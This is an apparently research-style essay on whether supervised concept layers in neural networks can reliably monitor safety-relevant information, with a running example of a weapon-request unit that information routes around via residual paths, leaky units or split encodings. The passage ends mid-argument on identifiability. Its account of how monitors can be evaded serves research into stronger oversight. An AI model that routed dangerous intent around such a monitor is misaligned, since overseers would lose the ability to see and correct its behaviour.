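# Can a supervised concept layer keep safety-relevant information from routing around it?

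## Concept layers and the residual paths beside them

A concept layer is a layer of a neural network in which each unit stands for something a person can name, such as a bone spur in an x-ray or the colour of a bird's wing. Developers train each unit to match human labels for its concept, and the network computes its output from the units. People can then inspect the layer to see what drove a prediction, or change a unit to get a different one. Many designs also include a second route to the output that bypasses the labelled units, because the labels rarely cover everything the task needs. This is a problem for anyone who uses the layer to monitor a model, because safety-relevant information might take the second route and change the model's behaviour without appearing in the labelled units.

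An ordinary network has no units of this kind. Each layer computes a list of numbers from the list before it, and nobody chose what any one number should mean. The list at a given point is the network's internal state, written h. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, hold one such list for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) writes the last step as ℓ_y = hᵀW_y. The model multiplies h by a learned vector W_y for each token y in its vocabulary, which gives the token's score, or logit. The higher the logit, the more likely the token. Any information the model has encoded about a request, including that it is dangerous, is somewhere in h. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to find it. A successful probe shows that the information is present in h but,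 as Madsen and colleagues point out, it doesn't show whether the output depends on it.

### From input to concepts to output

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave the idea its standard form. A concept predictor g turns the input x into concept scores ĉ = g(x), one for each labelled concept, and a label predictor f turns those scores into the output ŷ = f(ĉ). All the information f receives about the input comes through ĉ, which is why the model is called a bottleneck. One of the paper's two test cases is grading arthritis in knee x-rays. It uses 36,369 examples, each labelled for ten clinical signs such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the model outputs a severity grade from 0 to 3. Converting an existing network only requires resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a term to the training objective.

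The added term is the concept loss, which measures how far each score ĉ_j lies from the true value c_j. The task loss measures how far ŷ lies from the right answer y. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training on the two:

- *Independent* training fits g to the concept labels and, separately, fits f to the true concepts c. The two parts meet only when the model is in use.
- *Sequential* training fits g in the same way and then fits f to the scores that g produces, mistakes included.
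- *Joint* training fits both parts at once by minimising L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σ_j L_Cj(g_j(x), c_j), which is the task loss plus λ times the concept loss.

As λ shrinks to zero, the labels lose their influence and joint training yields an ordinary network; as λ grows, joint training approaches sequential training. In between, the task loss acts on g as well as f, so a unit can drift away from its label wherever that improves the output. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) illustrates this with a classifier that has units for "fur" and "tail", which cats and dogs share. If g learns to score fur slightly above tail for cats, and tail slightly above fur for dogs, f can identify the animal by comparing the two scores, although neither concept distinguishes cats from dogs. This is called leakage, meaning that a concept unit carries information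 beyond the concept it is named for. If g is trained on the labels alone and passes on only yes-or-no values, f can no longer use such differences in score, but the model usually predicts less well. Leakage occurs inside the labelled units, whereas a residual path runs beside them, and a model can have both.

### Changing a unit by hand

A concept intervention sets a concept unit to a chosen value and lets the rest of the network recompute the output. Koh and colleagues replaced two of the ten predicted concept scores on the knee x-rays with radiologists' readings, which cut the root-mean-square error from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. In their bird-recognition model the units hold unbounded scores, so they set a unit to the 5th percentile of its training values for "absent" and to the 95th for "present". In a joint knee model that gave the concept labels very little weight (λ = 0.01),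 however, putting in the true concept values made the predicted grades slightly worse, because the units no longer matched the concepts they were labeled with.

An intervention of this kind changes a concept's value in the model without changing the patient's condition. Correcting the "swelling" unit can therefore improve the model's predicted grade even if swelling goes along with arthritis without causing it. That suits an overseer, meaning whoever has to check and restrain a model, because an overseer needs to know what the model does with a concept. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes two other uses for interventions, giving the model an expert's hint before it answers and testing whether the model uses its concepts at all.

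A network that predicts concepts and output side by side from the same input, c ← x → y, fails that test completely. Koh and colleagues note that changing its concept readings has no effect on the output, even if the readings are accurate, because the network doesn't use them to compute the output. So accurate concept readings by themselves are no evidence that the concepts drive behaviour.

### Why the labelled concepts fall short

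How much a set of concepts leaves out has an exact measure in mutual information. I(a; b) is the number of bits that one variable tells about another:

I(a; b) = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

If you toss a fair coin and a friend correctly writes down the result, you can learn the result from the note, and the mutual information I(toss; note) is 1 bit. If the friend gets it wrong one time in ten, the mutual information drops to about 0.53 bits. If the friend writes down the toss of some other coin, it is zero. The note and your toss are then independent, so reading the note doesn't change the odds of heads.

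If you toss two coins and win a prize when they match, the first coin alone gives no information about the prize, since the odds are even whichever way it lands. But once you know the first coin, the second determines whether you win, so I(prize; second coin | first coin), where the bar means "given", is 1 bit.

For an input X, correct output Y and labelled concepts C, the concept set is complete when I(Y; X | C) = 0, meaning that the input gives no further information about the output once the concepts are known. Havasi and colleagues call this the Markovian assumption and show that concept bottlenecks implicitly rely on it. When I(Y; X | C) is above zero, a model that uses only the true concepts must be less accurate than one that uses the full input. For example, if only the first coin is labelled, a strict bottleneck can do no better than guess the prize.

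*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) uses a larger version of the same game, in which the output is the exclusive-or of m independent coin flips. Knowing m − 1 of the flips still leaves prediction at chance. Real tasks are seldom this extreme, but the example shows that the number of concepts in a list is not a measure of its completeness. Yeh and colleagues instead measure how much of a model's accuracy advantage over random guessing remains when only the concept scores are available. A full score on that test does not prove that the concepts hold all the relevant information, so Havasi and colleagues use the ratio I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X), which reaches 1 exactly when the set is complete.

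Both measures can use the correct answer as their reference, but an overseer cares more about what the model actually outputs, right or wrong. In *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026) treat completeness as how well the concepts can reproduce the model's own outputs. For concepts that an algorithm extracts from a trained model, they bound any shortfall in completeness by the error in reconstructing the model's internal state from the concepts.

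Concept sets are usually incomplete because labels cost money and, according to Espinosa Zarlenga, developers can hardly know in advance which concepts a future task will need. Automatic pipelines that propose concepts without human labelling help, but the resulting models still tend to perform worse than unrestricted networks. For language models the gap is permanent, because they predict the next piece of text and no list of topics can determine whether that should be "but" or "however".

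### What developers add beside the layer

The usual remedy is a residual path, written r, which is any route from the internal state to the output that bypasses the labelled concept units. Other names for it in the literature are side channel, sidepath and bypass connection.

Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *Concept Bottleneck Model with Additional Unsupervised Concepts*, widen the concept layer. For bird recognition, they keep 112 labelled units and add 144 that no label constrains. Havasi and colleagues also add yes-or-no variables that the model learns without labels, and *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) gives a text generator an unsupervised layer to supply the broader context that its concept layer lacks. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, leave the layer unchanged and add a connection that bypasses it. Madsen and colleagues combine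 two further forms in Steerling-8B, a language model with a concept layer just before its output. In that model, k̂ is the part of the internal state that the labelled concepts account for, and û is the part assigned to concepts discovered in training without labels.

| Form of residual path | What it adds | What people can see of it | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unsupervised units | Further units r, so that the output is f(ĉ, r) | Each unit's value, but no name for it | Sawada and Nakamura; Havasi and colleagues |
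| Skip connection | A second predictor that works on h directly and adds its score to f(ĉ) | The size of the added score | Yuksekgonul and colleagues |
| Unlabelled "discovered" concepts | û, a weighted sum of learned directions | Which directions are active; a meaning only if someone works it out afterwards | Madsen and colleagues |
| Leftover term | ε = h − k̂ − û, whatever the concepts fail to account for | Its contribution to each logit | Madsen and colleagues |

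In Sawada and Nakamura's model, the weights on the concept units also vary with the input, so information can reach the output through those weights even if the extra units are inactive. The leftover term is the most permissive entry in the table because it is defined so that k̂, û and ε add up to h, which means everything in h can reach the output when all three are present.

Despite their differences, these models share a skeleton. Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, write it as

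p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) p(r | x) p(y | c, r)

with the sum running over all values of c and r (they write z for the side channel). One predictor produces the concepts from the input, another produces the residual from the same input, and a third combines them. Nothing in the formula confines r to what the concepts leave out. In the extreme case the output follows r alone and the concepts have no influence.

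Developers hope that the residual will supply only the information the labelled units miss. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained the concept part first, froze it, and then fitted the skip connection to the remaining errors. In their analysis, the connection changed predictions where the concept part had been wrong and left confident ones alone, though they warn that it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient. But Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, observe that a residual can also encode the labelled concepts. And when Debot and Marra trained models to add handwritten digits, a task for which the labelled concepts suffice, models trained only for accuracy still made heavy use of the side channel. Even if someone could write a complete set of concepts, that alone would not stop a model from using the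 residual.

As a result, interventions work less well. Koh and colleagues warned in 2020 that a direct connection from input to output prevents clean intervention on a single concept, because the connection may be computing that concept too. In the model from *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), an intervention updates the concept route but by design leaves the side channel at its old value. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a common weakness of residual designs. Its model learns how concepts and the residual vary together, so that correcting one shifts the other.

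### The weapon unit

An AI assistant built this way might have a unit in its concept layer labeled "seeks help with a weapon". Let s be 1 if the user is actually seeking such help and 0 if not, and let ŝ be the unit's reading. Here s is the safety-relevant variable, meaning a fact about the input or the model's course of action that an overseer needs to see. Other units cover topics such as chemistry, fiction and home repair, and a residual r carries whatever else the assistant needs to write fluent, relevant text.

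Suppose a user asks for help with a short story in which a character builds a bomb, and presses for details that only a real device would need, so s = 1. If ŝ is 0.95, the overseer is alerted as intended. If ŝ is 0.03, the assistant may have missed the user's purpose altogether and written the scene as it would for any novelist. That is an ordinary classification error, which is still a problem, but the reply isn't tailored to the purpose. Alternatively, the purpose may be present in r, and the reply may shift towards instructions that work. This is a bypass, because information about s has reached the output by a route other than the unit labelled for s. An overseer who reads only the concept layer can't distinguish the missed purpose from the bypass.

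Ordinary training can produce this kind of bypass without any scheming by the model. Suppose the people who labelled the training data rarely marked a weapon request as one when it was framed as fiction. The concept loss then trains the weapon-request unit to keep its activation low on such prompts. The task loss trains the model to predict the next text in a conversation, which often depends on the user's real purpose. Both losses can be low when r carries that purpose and ŝ does not.

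An overseer who takes a unit's low activation to mean that the request is safe will let the reply through. Repairs can fail too. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes handling harmful output from the company's model, Steerling-8B, by finding the concepts that drove the output and then suppressing them while the model runs. One of its examples is a prompt that leads to instructions for explosive devices. If the information that drives the output is in the residual, an audit of the labelled concepts can identify the wrong ones, and setting the weapon unit to zero may leave the instructions unchanged.

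The question is when r can carry information about s that changes the output without appearing in ŝ, and which kinds of supervision or assumptions could rule that out. The answer depends largely on identifiability, which means that the data and assumptions allow only one answer for the hidden factors, apart from harmless relabelling such as a change of order or scale. Without identifiability, two networks can match every label and output equally well but divide the information between ĉ and r differently.

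## What "nothing gets round the layer" means exactly

A bypass requires both that r contains information about s and that the output changes with that information. Finding s in the residual path with a probe shows only the first. If r is a list of 500 numbers, one of which equals s, the final layer may still give that number a weight of zero. A reply can also depend heavily on r for grammar and word choice even though r contains nothing about s.

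Bypass-free can therefore be defined in terms of the output or r. The first definition requires that the output not vary with s when the concept layer is held fixed. The second requires that the information be absent from r. This is stricter than necessary, but it rules out a bypass whatever the final layer does with r, including after more training. It does not, however, ensure that the output responds to the weapon unit. Espinosa Zarlenga points out more generally that interventions also depend on the label predictor, so no property of the concept representations alone can show that interventions work.

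Debot and Marra describe a way to shut the residual off completely. They replace r with a value that does not depend on the input, so p(y | c, x) = p(y | c) and the input affects the output only through the concepts. This removes every bypass through r, along with everything else r supplied. An overseer who only needs to track s can let r vary with the input as long as r reveals nothing about s. But "reveals nothing" has several possible meanings, and some of them still allow a bypass.

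### A copy and a split

Let s be a fair bit, so that dangerous and harmless requests are equally common. A natural first requirement is that r should add no information about s beyond what the concept layer already shows, that is, I(r; s | ĉ) = 0.

Suppose a model's weapon unit is always right (ŝ = s) and its residual is a copy (r = s). Given the weapon unit, r adds no information about s, so I(r; s | ĉ) is zero. But the final layer could still use r and ignore the unit, in which case the reply doesn't change when the overseer sets ŝ to 0 on a dangerous request. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* describes the same problem in trained models, where changing the concepts has no effect on the output when their share of the total predictive importance is close to zero.

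A copy does little harm while the weapon unit is accurate, since the overseer can see s. The copy matters when someone tries to suppress the behaviour, or when the unit begins to miss requests that r still detects. If the unit were stuck at 0, I(r; s | ĉ) would rise to one bit. So the measure detects a copy only on data where the unit has already failed.

Requiring I(r; s) = 0 instead would exclude the copy, for which I(r; s) is 1 bit. However, a network can also divide s between two places so that neither reveals it alone. Let k be another fair bit that has nothing to do with s, such as whether the prompt has an even number of characters. Suppose the fiction unit scores a story at 0.90 when k = 0 and at 0.91 when k = 1. And let r = s XOR k, which is 1 when exactly one of the two bits is 1:

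| s | k | r = s XOR k |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

r is 0 half the time whether s is 0 or 1, so I(r; s) = 0. I(r; s | ĉ) is also zero, because the weapon unit already shows s. Yet the final layer can recover s exactly by reading k from the second decimal of the fiction score and computing r XOR k. If the overseer sets ŝ to 0, the reply will still follow the real s.

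Any labelled concept that is unrelated to s and present about half the time, such as "written in English", could serve as the bit k. The split would then work even if every concept unit were perfectly accurate.

Nothing in ordinary training particularly favors such a contrived split. A penalty on I(r; s) might favor it, though, because the penalty would apply to the copy but not to the split. In any case, a definition that supports a guarantee has to exclude both.

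### An independent residual

Both examples fail if r has to be independent of s and the whole concept layer taken together, I(r; s, ĉ) = 0.

| What r tells about | Copy | Split |
|---|---|---|
| s, given the concept layer | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| s alone | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| s and the concept layer together | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The final layer receives only ĉ and r, so the chance of an output ŷ is an average over the values of r:

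p(ŷ | ĉ, s) = Σ_r p(ŷ | ĉ, r) p(r | ĉ, s)

= Σ_r p(ŷ | ĉ, r) p(r)

The second line follows because, when r is independent of ĉ and s together, knowing them does not change the probability of any value of r. The right side no longer contains s, so the output depends on s only through ĉ.

For a model that nobody touches, the weaker requirement I(r; s | ĉ) = 0 would lead to the same conclusion, with p(r | ĉ) in place of p(r), and the copy would pass. The difference shows up when someone intervenes. Suppose the overseer overwrites ŝ with a value a, while r and the other concept units, written ĉ_o, keep the values they got from the input. The chance of ŷ is now

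Σ_r p(ŷ | a, ĉ_o, r) p(r | ĉ_o, s)

With an independent residual, the last factor is still p(r), so s drops out. With the copy, the last factor is nonzero only when r = s, and with the split, only when r = s XOR k. With either the copy or the split, the real request still drives the reply after the overseer changes the unit.

Full independence is sufficient but restrictive. If there are units for chemistry and fiction, r can't carry information about chemistry or fiction either, which would make it a poor source of vocabulary. It is also enough that r carries no information about s or ŝ given the other units, i.e. I(r; s, ŝ | ĉ_o) = 0. The last factor then becomes p(r | ĉ_o), which again doesn't depend on s, and the copy and the split are each still 1 bit. r can then supply chemical terms in a chemistry answer, but among prompts with the same readings on the other units, it must be unrelated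 to whether the user wants a weapon.

Espinosa Zarlenga's paper includes a condition called localization that also excludes both examples. A unit meets it if, given the rest of the representation, it is as informative about the correct answer as the true concept is given the other true concepts. In the copy and the split, the rest of the representation already determines s, so the weapon unit adds no information and fails the condition, provided that s matters to the correct answer. None of these quantities is easy to compute for a real network because, as Espinosa Zarlenga notes, mutual information can only be estimated when representations are continuous and high-dimensional.

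### Clean concept units

Even if the residual is independent of s, s can still reach the output through units meant to represent other concepts. Those units must therefore satisfy a second condition, I(ĉ_o; s | c_o) = 0, where ĉ_o is their scores and c_o is the true values of their concepts. Given those true values, the scores should contain no further information about s. Units that meet this condition are clean. A clean chemistry unit may correlate with weapon requests to the extent that chemistry does, but it may not score homework at 0.90 and bombs at 0.91 when the true chemistry value is the same for both. The condition applies to the other units as a group because two units could together encode information about s that neither encodes alone.

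If a model has an independent residual and clean units, and the overseer overwrites the weapon unit, any remaining connection between s and the output exists because other concepts really do accompany s. When concepts are correlated, "bypass-free" can't mean more than that unless we remove chemistry from the assistant altogether.

Published definitions of leakage are close to this one. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) separates extra information about the task from extra information about other concepts, which it calls interconcept leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga writes the interconcept kind as I(ĉ_i; c_j) > I(c_i; c_j), meaning that unit i carries more information about concept j than concept i itself does. This comparison can miss a leak, because a unit that predicts its own concept poorly can pick up a little information about s and still carry less about s than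 an accurate unit would.

All of these measures also depend on the test data. If every story in a test set were a disguised weapon request, no calculation on that set could show whether the fiction unit responds to fiction or to danger. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) avoids this problem by defining leakage causally, in terms of interventions on the factors behind the input. Here, that means varying the danger while keeping the fictional framing the same.

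### Trained models leak

Concept units in trained models often carry much more information than the concepts they are named for. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) cut the concept layer of the knee x-ray model down to a single unit, trying each of the ten clinical signs in turn. Predicting severity from the true value of one sign gave a root-mean-square error of 0.59 to 0.80 of a grade, depending on the sign. Jointly trained models with one unit had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 for joint training with all ten. The single unit must therefore have carried a good deal of other information about the knee.

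Sequentially trained models did much worse than the joint ones, and Margeloiu and colleagues describe them as similar to the true-concept baseline. They argue that training a concept predictor on concept labels alone does not reward it for encoding the final answer. But the sequential models had lower error than the baseline for nine of the ten signs and equal error for the tenth. The differences were small, mostly a few hundredths of a grade, but they suggest that some extra information gets through even without joint training.

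*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this on a standard collection of handwritten digits, with concepts deliberately chosen to be useless for the task. The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test data and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. The two labelled concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". Every concept label was therefore 0, so a model that used only the true concepts could do no better than 50% accuracy, the same as guessing. The researchers trained a network on these labels, froze it, and trained a second network to tell odd from even using the first network's two concept scores. The second network was right 69% of the time.

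The scores were useful because they varied from one image to the next. A network's score for "is a four" depends on how far the image lies from the network's decision boundary. In this experiment the score tracked the main direction of variation among the images, with a correlation of −0.72, and that direction alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. Nobody had trained the concept units to carry this information. A home-repair unit that stays close to zero on every prompt could carry s in the same way, through small differences between its readings.

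Adding an unlabelled unit does not necessarily remove the extra information from the labelled ones. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' experiments, the input came from three independent random numbers, and the task was to say whether at least two were positive. Only the signs of the first two had labels. The researchers used AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, to measure how well each unit predicted the third number's sign. With only the two labelled units, each scored about 0.75. With an unlabelled unit added, the labelled units still scored 0.68 and 0.69, while the unlabelled unit averaged 0.4 and varied widely between training runs. The unlabelled unit sometimes also picked up the two labelled concepts.

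Mahinpei and colleagues also tried a method that removes correlations between units. Each of three digit concepts could still be predicted from any of the units they tested, because two variables can be uncorrelated without being independent.

### Minimal concept bottleneck models

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces the problem to the training objective. The concept loss rewards a unit for encoding its concept but does not penalise it for encoding anything else. In the worst case, a unit's representation could encode the whole input and still satisfy the loss.

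Their remedy is to require I(z_j; x | c_j) = 0, where z_j is the representation that unit j passes on. Given the true concept, the unit should contain no further information about the input. This is an information bottleneck, a standard device for keeping what matters about one variable and discarding the rest. Training maximises

log q(ŷ | z) + β Σ_j log q(ĉ_j | z_j) − γ Σ_j KL( p(z_j | x) ‖ q(z_j | c_j) )

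The first two terms reward correct outputs and correct concepts. In the third, q(z_j | c_j) predicts the unit's value from the concept label alone, and KL measures how far the unit's actual distribution is from that prediction. With the bell-shaped distributions that Almudévar and colleagues use, the third term penalises squared distance. For a yes-or-no concept, it pulls the unit towards +3 if the concept is present and towards −3 if it is absent. The model also adds random noise with a variance of 1 to each unit, so a systematic difference of 0.01 between two readings, like the one that carried k, would convey only about 0.00002 bits.

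If the requirement holds exactly, the units are clean, even as a group, because each one is its own concept plus separate noise. Interventions also have a firmer basis, because a minimal model has a defined distribution of unit values for each concept value, and the overseer can draw from it. In an ordinary model, a unit's value also depends on other things, so nobody can say what it should be when the concept is present, and developers use the 5th and 95th percentiles instead.

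Almudévar and colleagues report that ordinary concept bottleneck models let extra information through even in simple settings, some of it useful for the task and some not. Their minimal models did enforce a bottleneck but, as with any strict bottleneck, are less accurate when the labelled concepts are incomplete. Training with a finite γ reduces the leak without eliminating it, because the task term still rewards any extra information that helps.

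The remedy also applies only to the units, so a model with a residual path could move the information they lose into r, where the third term has no effect. Minimal units would therefore also need an independent residual.

### Do yes-or-no scores solve the problem?

A simpler remedy is a "hard" layer, which rounds every score to 0 or 1. Havasi and colleagues say hard layers avoid leakage, and *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* treats this as true by definition. The digit test supports this claim. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) repeated the test in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, using a nearest-neighbour classifier in place of the second network (they give the missing digits as 3 and 4). Accuracy was 67.3% with graded scores and 50.5% with rounded ones.

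Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) disagree in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, citing another result from Mahinpei and colleagues. In that experiment, the "concepts" were meaningless bits that each recorded which side of a random plane an image fell on. One bit predicted whether the number in an image was odd or even with 56% accuracy, and a hundred bits reached 78%. Graded versions of the same hundred bits reached 92%, not far from the 99% a network got from the pixels.

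The disagreement is largely about what counts as leakage. A random plane separates some digits from others, so its true labels contain information about whether a digit is odd or even. A unit that passes on only those labels isn't leaking. The result does show that a long list of concepts can jointly reveal something nobody meant to include. That is less worrying for an overseer, who can read the same units and draw the same inference.

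Rounding doesn't make a unit clean, though, if its mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose a fiction unit outputs 1 for every story except those that ask for a working bomb, for which it outputs 0. Among stories, the unit's output then reveals s completely. This can happen without joint training, because such stories may be harder for a concept predictor to classify as fiction.

Rounding also discards the model's uncertainty, which can be valuable. Lockhart and colleagues built a dataset in which the concept was impossible to determine for one of the two classes. Accuracy with rounded scores was 52%. When they ran the concept predictor many times with random neurons switched off, rounded each result and averaged them, accuracy rose to 95%. They count this as a legitimate use of uncertainty. By the clean-units condition it is a leak, because the average reveals the class when the true concept does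 not. If a model were unsure about "fiction" mainly when a request was dangerous, the same average would reveal s.

Rounding also has no effect on the residual. The split still works with hard units if k is an accurately labelled concept such as "written in English". Hard scores can therefore reduce leakage considerably, but they cannot replace an independent residual.

### Facts without labels, and decisions made earlier

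Both conditions contain s, so somebody has to supply its values. A fact that nobody has labelled has no unit, so any use the model makes of it is a bypass by definition. It is also impossible to check whether r is independent of an unrecorded variable. Cutting r off from the input, as Debot and Marra do, would cover unlabelled facts too, but it loses the fluency and detail that r was meant to provide.

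Espinosa Zarlenga's defence of leakage conflicts with the requirement that nothing gets round the layer. It counts leakage as benign only if the residual R holds nearly all the information about the correct answer Y that is in the input X but missing from the labelled concepts C. This condition is called sufficiency, I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). If an unlabelled s affects the correct answer, a residual that meets this condition must carry as much of s as the answer depends on. That may be fine for a bird's species, but for a dangerous purpose, good task performance conflicts directly with preventing bypasses until someone labels s.

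Wrong labels can cause the same problem in a form that is harder to detect. In the earlier case of mislabelled fiction, suppose every fictional weapon request is marked as harmless. A residual could carry the user's real purpose on fictional prompts and a random value with the same odds on all others. It would be independent of both the recorded label and a concept layer trained to match it, so a check against the label would pass. Only a check against the real purpose would reveal the bypass.

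The layer's position sets another limit. Sun and colleagues note that the concept layer typically sits just before the network's last layer, after most of the computation is done. The one-unit x-ray models show that this matters because, as Margeloiu and colleagues put it, the joint model learns information about the target before the concept layer.

An assistant might recognise a weapon request in its early layers and settle there on a detailed, step-by-step reply. Its concept layer has a unit for "step-by-step instructions", which correctly reads 1, and the output follows that unit. The residual r is pure noise, so it is independent, and the units are clean because the reply will contain step-by-step instructions. But setting the weapon unit to 0 changes nothing, because the assistant has already used s. If the weapon unit also happens to read 0, the overseer sees only that the reply will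 contain instructions, as it would for a recipe.

In a transformer, the early layers for each token also read the early-layer states of the tokens before it. If the concept layer comes after all of these early layers, resetting the weapon unit at one token can change the next word but not the early-layer states already computed. A plan formed in those states remains available to every later token.

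## Why labels on the concepts leave the residual undetermined

Whether training produces an independent residual and clean units depends on what the training data can determine. Concept labels provide data about the concepts c but none about what the residual r should contain. Statisticians studied this problem in independent component analysis (ICA) long before concept models existed, and their results imply that concept labels alone can't determine what goes into the residual.

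### Hidden factors behind an unknown mixing

Independent component analysis (ICA) starts from data that several hidden factors have produced together. In the usual example, several people talk at once and several microphones record the mixture. Let z₁, …, zₙ be the hidden factors (the voices) and x the recordings. ICA assumes that the factors are statistically independent and that x = f(z), where the mixing function f is unknown but invertible, so the recordings keep all the information about the voices. The aim is to undo f and recover each voice from x alone. In a photograph, the factors might be an object's position, colour and lighting. In a prompt, they might be the user's purpose, topic and tone.

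This works if f is linear, meaning that each microphone records a weighted sum of the voices. Independence then determines the factors up to their order and scale, as long as at most one has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Gaussian factors are a problem because two of them with equal spread form a round cloud when plotted against each other, and a round cloud looks the same after a rotation. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives two new factors, each an equal blend of the old ones, that are also independent and Gaussian, so we can't tell from the data which pair is the original.

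*Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen et al., 2021) formally defines identifiability. A class of models is identifiable if any two models in it that produce the same distribution of data are equivalent, apart from ambiguities agreed in advance. For nonlinear mixing, these ambiguities are the order of the factors and an invertible rescaling of each factor separately, so two models are not equivalent if a factor in one is a blend of two factors in the other.

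### Two ways to build false factors

With nonlinear mixing, blends are unavoidable. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998) showed in *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis* that if the mixing function is unrestricted, there are always infinitely many solutions, which differ in more than order and scale. Later papers usually cite the 1999 journal version. Hyvärinen's summary of that version in *Publications* adds the condition that the data have no structure over time.

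The idea behind the proof goes back to a construction that Georges Darmois published in 1952. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) gives it for two observed variables:

g(x₁, x₂) = P(X₂ < x₂ | X₁ = x₁)

If x₁ is a person's height and x₂ their weight, g is the person's weight percentile among people of the same height. These percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 1 at every height, so g is independent of height. Height and g together also determine weight, so they meet ICA's standards for a pair of hidden factors. Weight and the height percentile among people of the same weight meet them too, and the construction can start from any smooth combination of the two measurements. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls this result absurd, since independence alone would let any observed variable count as a hidden factor. Gresele and colleagues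 add that the construction yields independent factors even when the real ones were dependent. Independence among learned factors is therefore not evidence that they are the real ones.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version in which the mixing is complete. Their Theorem 1 covers any two or more independent factors with a probability density. It states that infinitely many invertible functions turn these factors into new ones with exactly the same distribution, while almost everywhere each new factor depends on every old one. The proof builds such a function in four steps:

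1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile by the value at that percentile of a standard Gaussian, which makes the cloud of points round.
3. Rotate the cloud, using a matrix with no zero entries so that every factor enters every other.
4. Undo steps 2 and 1, which restores the original distribution.

In effect, the stretching in the first two steps gives every distribution the weakness that Gaussian factors have in linear ICA. For example, two uniform factors z₁ = 0.9 and z₂ = 0.5 have Gaussian values of 1.28 and 0. A 45-degree rotation turns these into 0.91 and 0.91, and mapping them back to uniform factors gives 0.82 and 0.82. Lowering only the real factor z₁ to 0.1 lowers both new factors to 0.18.

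A model built on the new factors can still produce exactly the same data, because it can reverse the four steps before applying f. Anyone who sees only x cannot tell the two models apart, however much data they collect.

Both constructions assume that the mixing is invertible. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a small example of the ambiguity that noise adds. A lamp shows red half the time and green half the time. In one model, concept A is present in three quarters of cases and gives red two times out of three, while concept B is present in the remaining quarter and always gives green. In the other model, one concept always gives red, another always gives green, and each occurs half the time. Both models predict the same color frequencies. After a green light, however, A and B are equally likely under the first model, while under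 the second the concept present must be the one that gives green.

Squires and Ravikumar also point to a practical version of the problem in sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a model's internal state from a small number of learned features. Training the same autoencoder on the same data with a different random seed can produce very different features. The unlabelled "discovered" concepts in a residual path may also depend on the seed.

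### Three residuals for one set of labels

Concept models have an advantage over ICA because people have labelled some of the factors. The simplest case that shows how much the labels help has one labelled concept and one other factor. Let c be a bit that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, such as whether a request seeks help with a weapon. Let v be everything else, such as how technical the user wants the reply to be, written as a single number that is uniform on [0, 1) and independent of c. The labels are perfect, and the concept unit's output ĉ equals c on every input.

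Here are three residuals that the model could learn, with their values for a user who wants a fairly plain reply (v = 0.3):

| Residual r | r when c = 0 | r when c = 1 | How to recover v | v recovered after resetting ĉ from 1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0.30 | 0.30 | r | 0.30 |
| (v + c)/2 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 2r − c | 1.30, which is impossible |
| (v + c/2) mod 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 | (r − c/2) mod 1 | 0.80 |

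("Mod 1" means keeping only the part after the decimal point, so 1.3 becomes 0.3.)

In every row, ĉ and r together determine c and v exactly, so a suitable final layer can compute the output the task requires from any of the three. All three have the same concept loss, because the unit is the same, and the same lowest possible task loss. More data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them, since this equivalence holds on every possible input.

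When r = v, resetting the weapon unit works as the designers hoped, and the model produces the output it would give for a harmless request at the same technical level.

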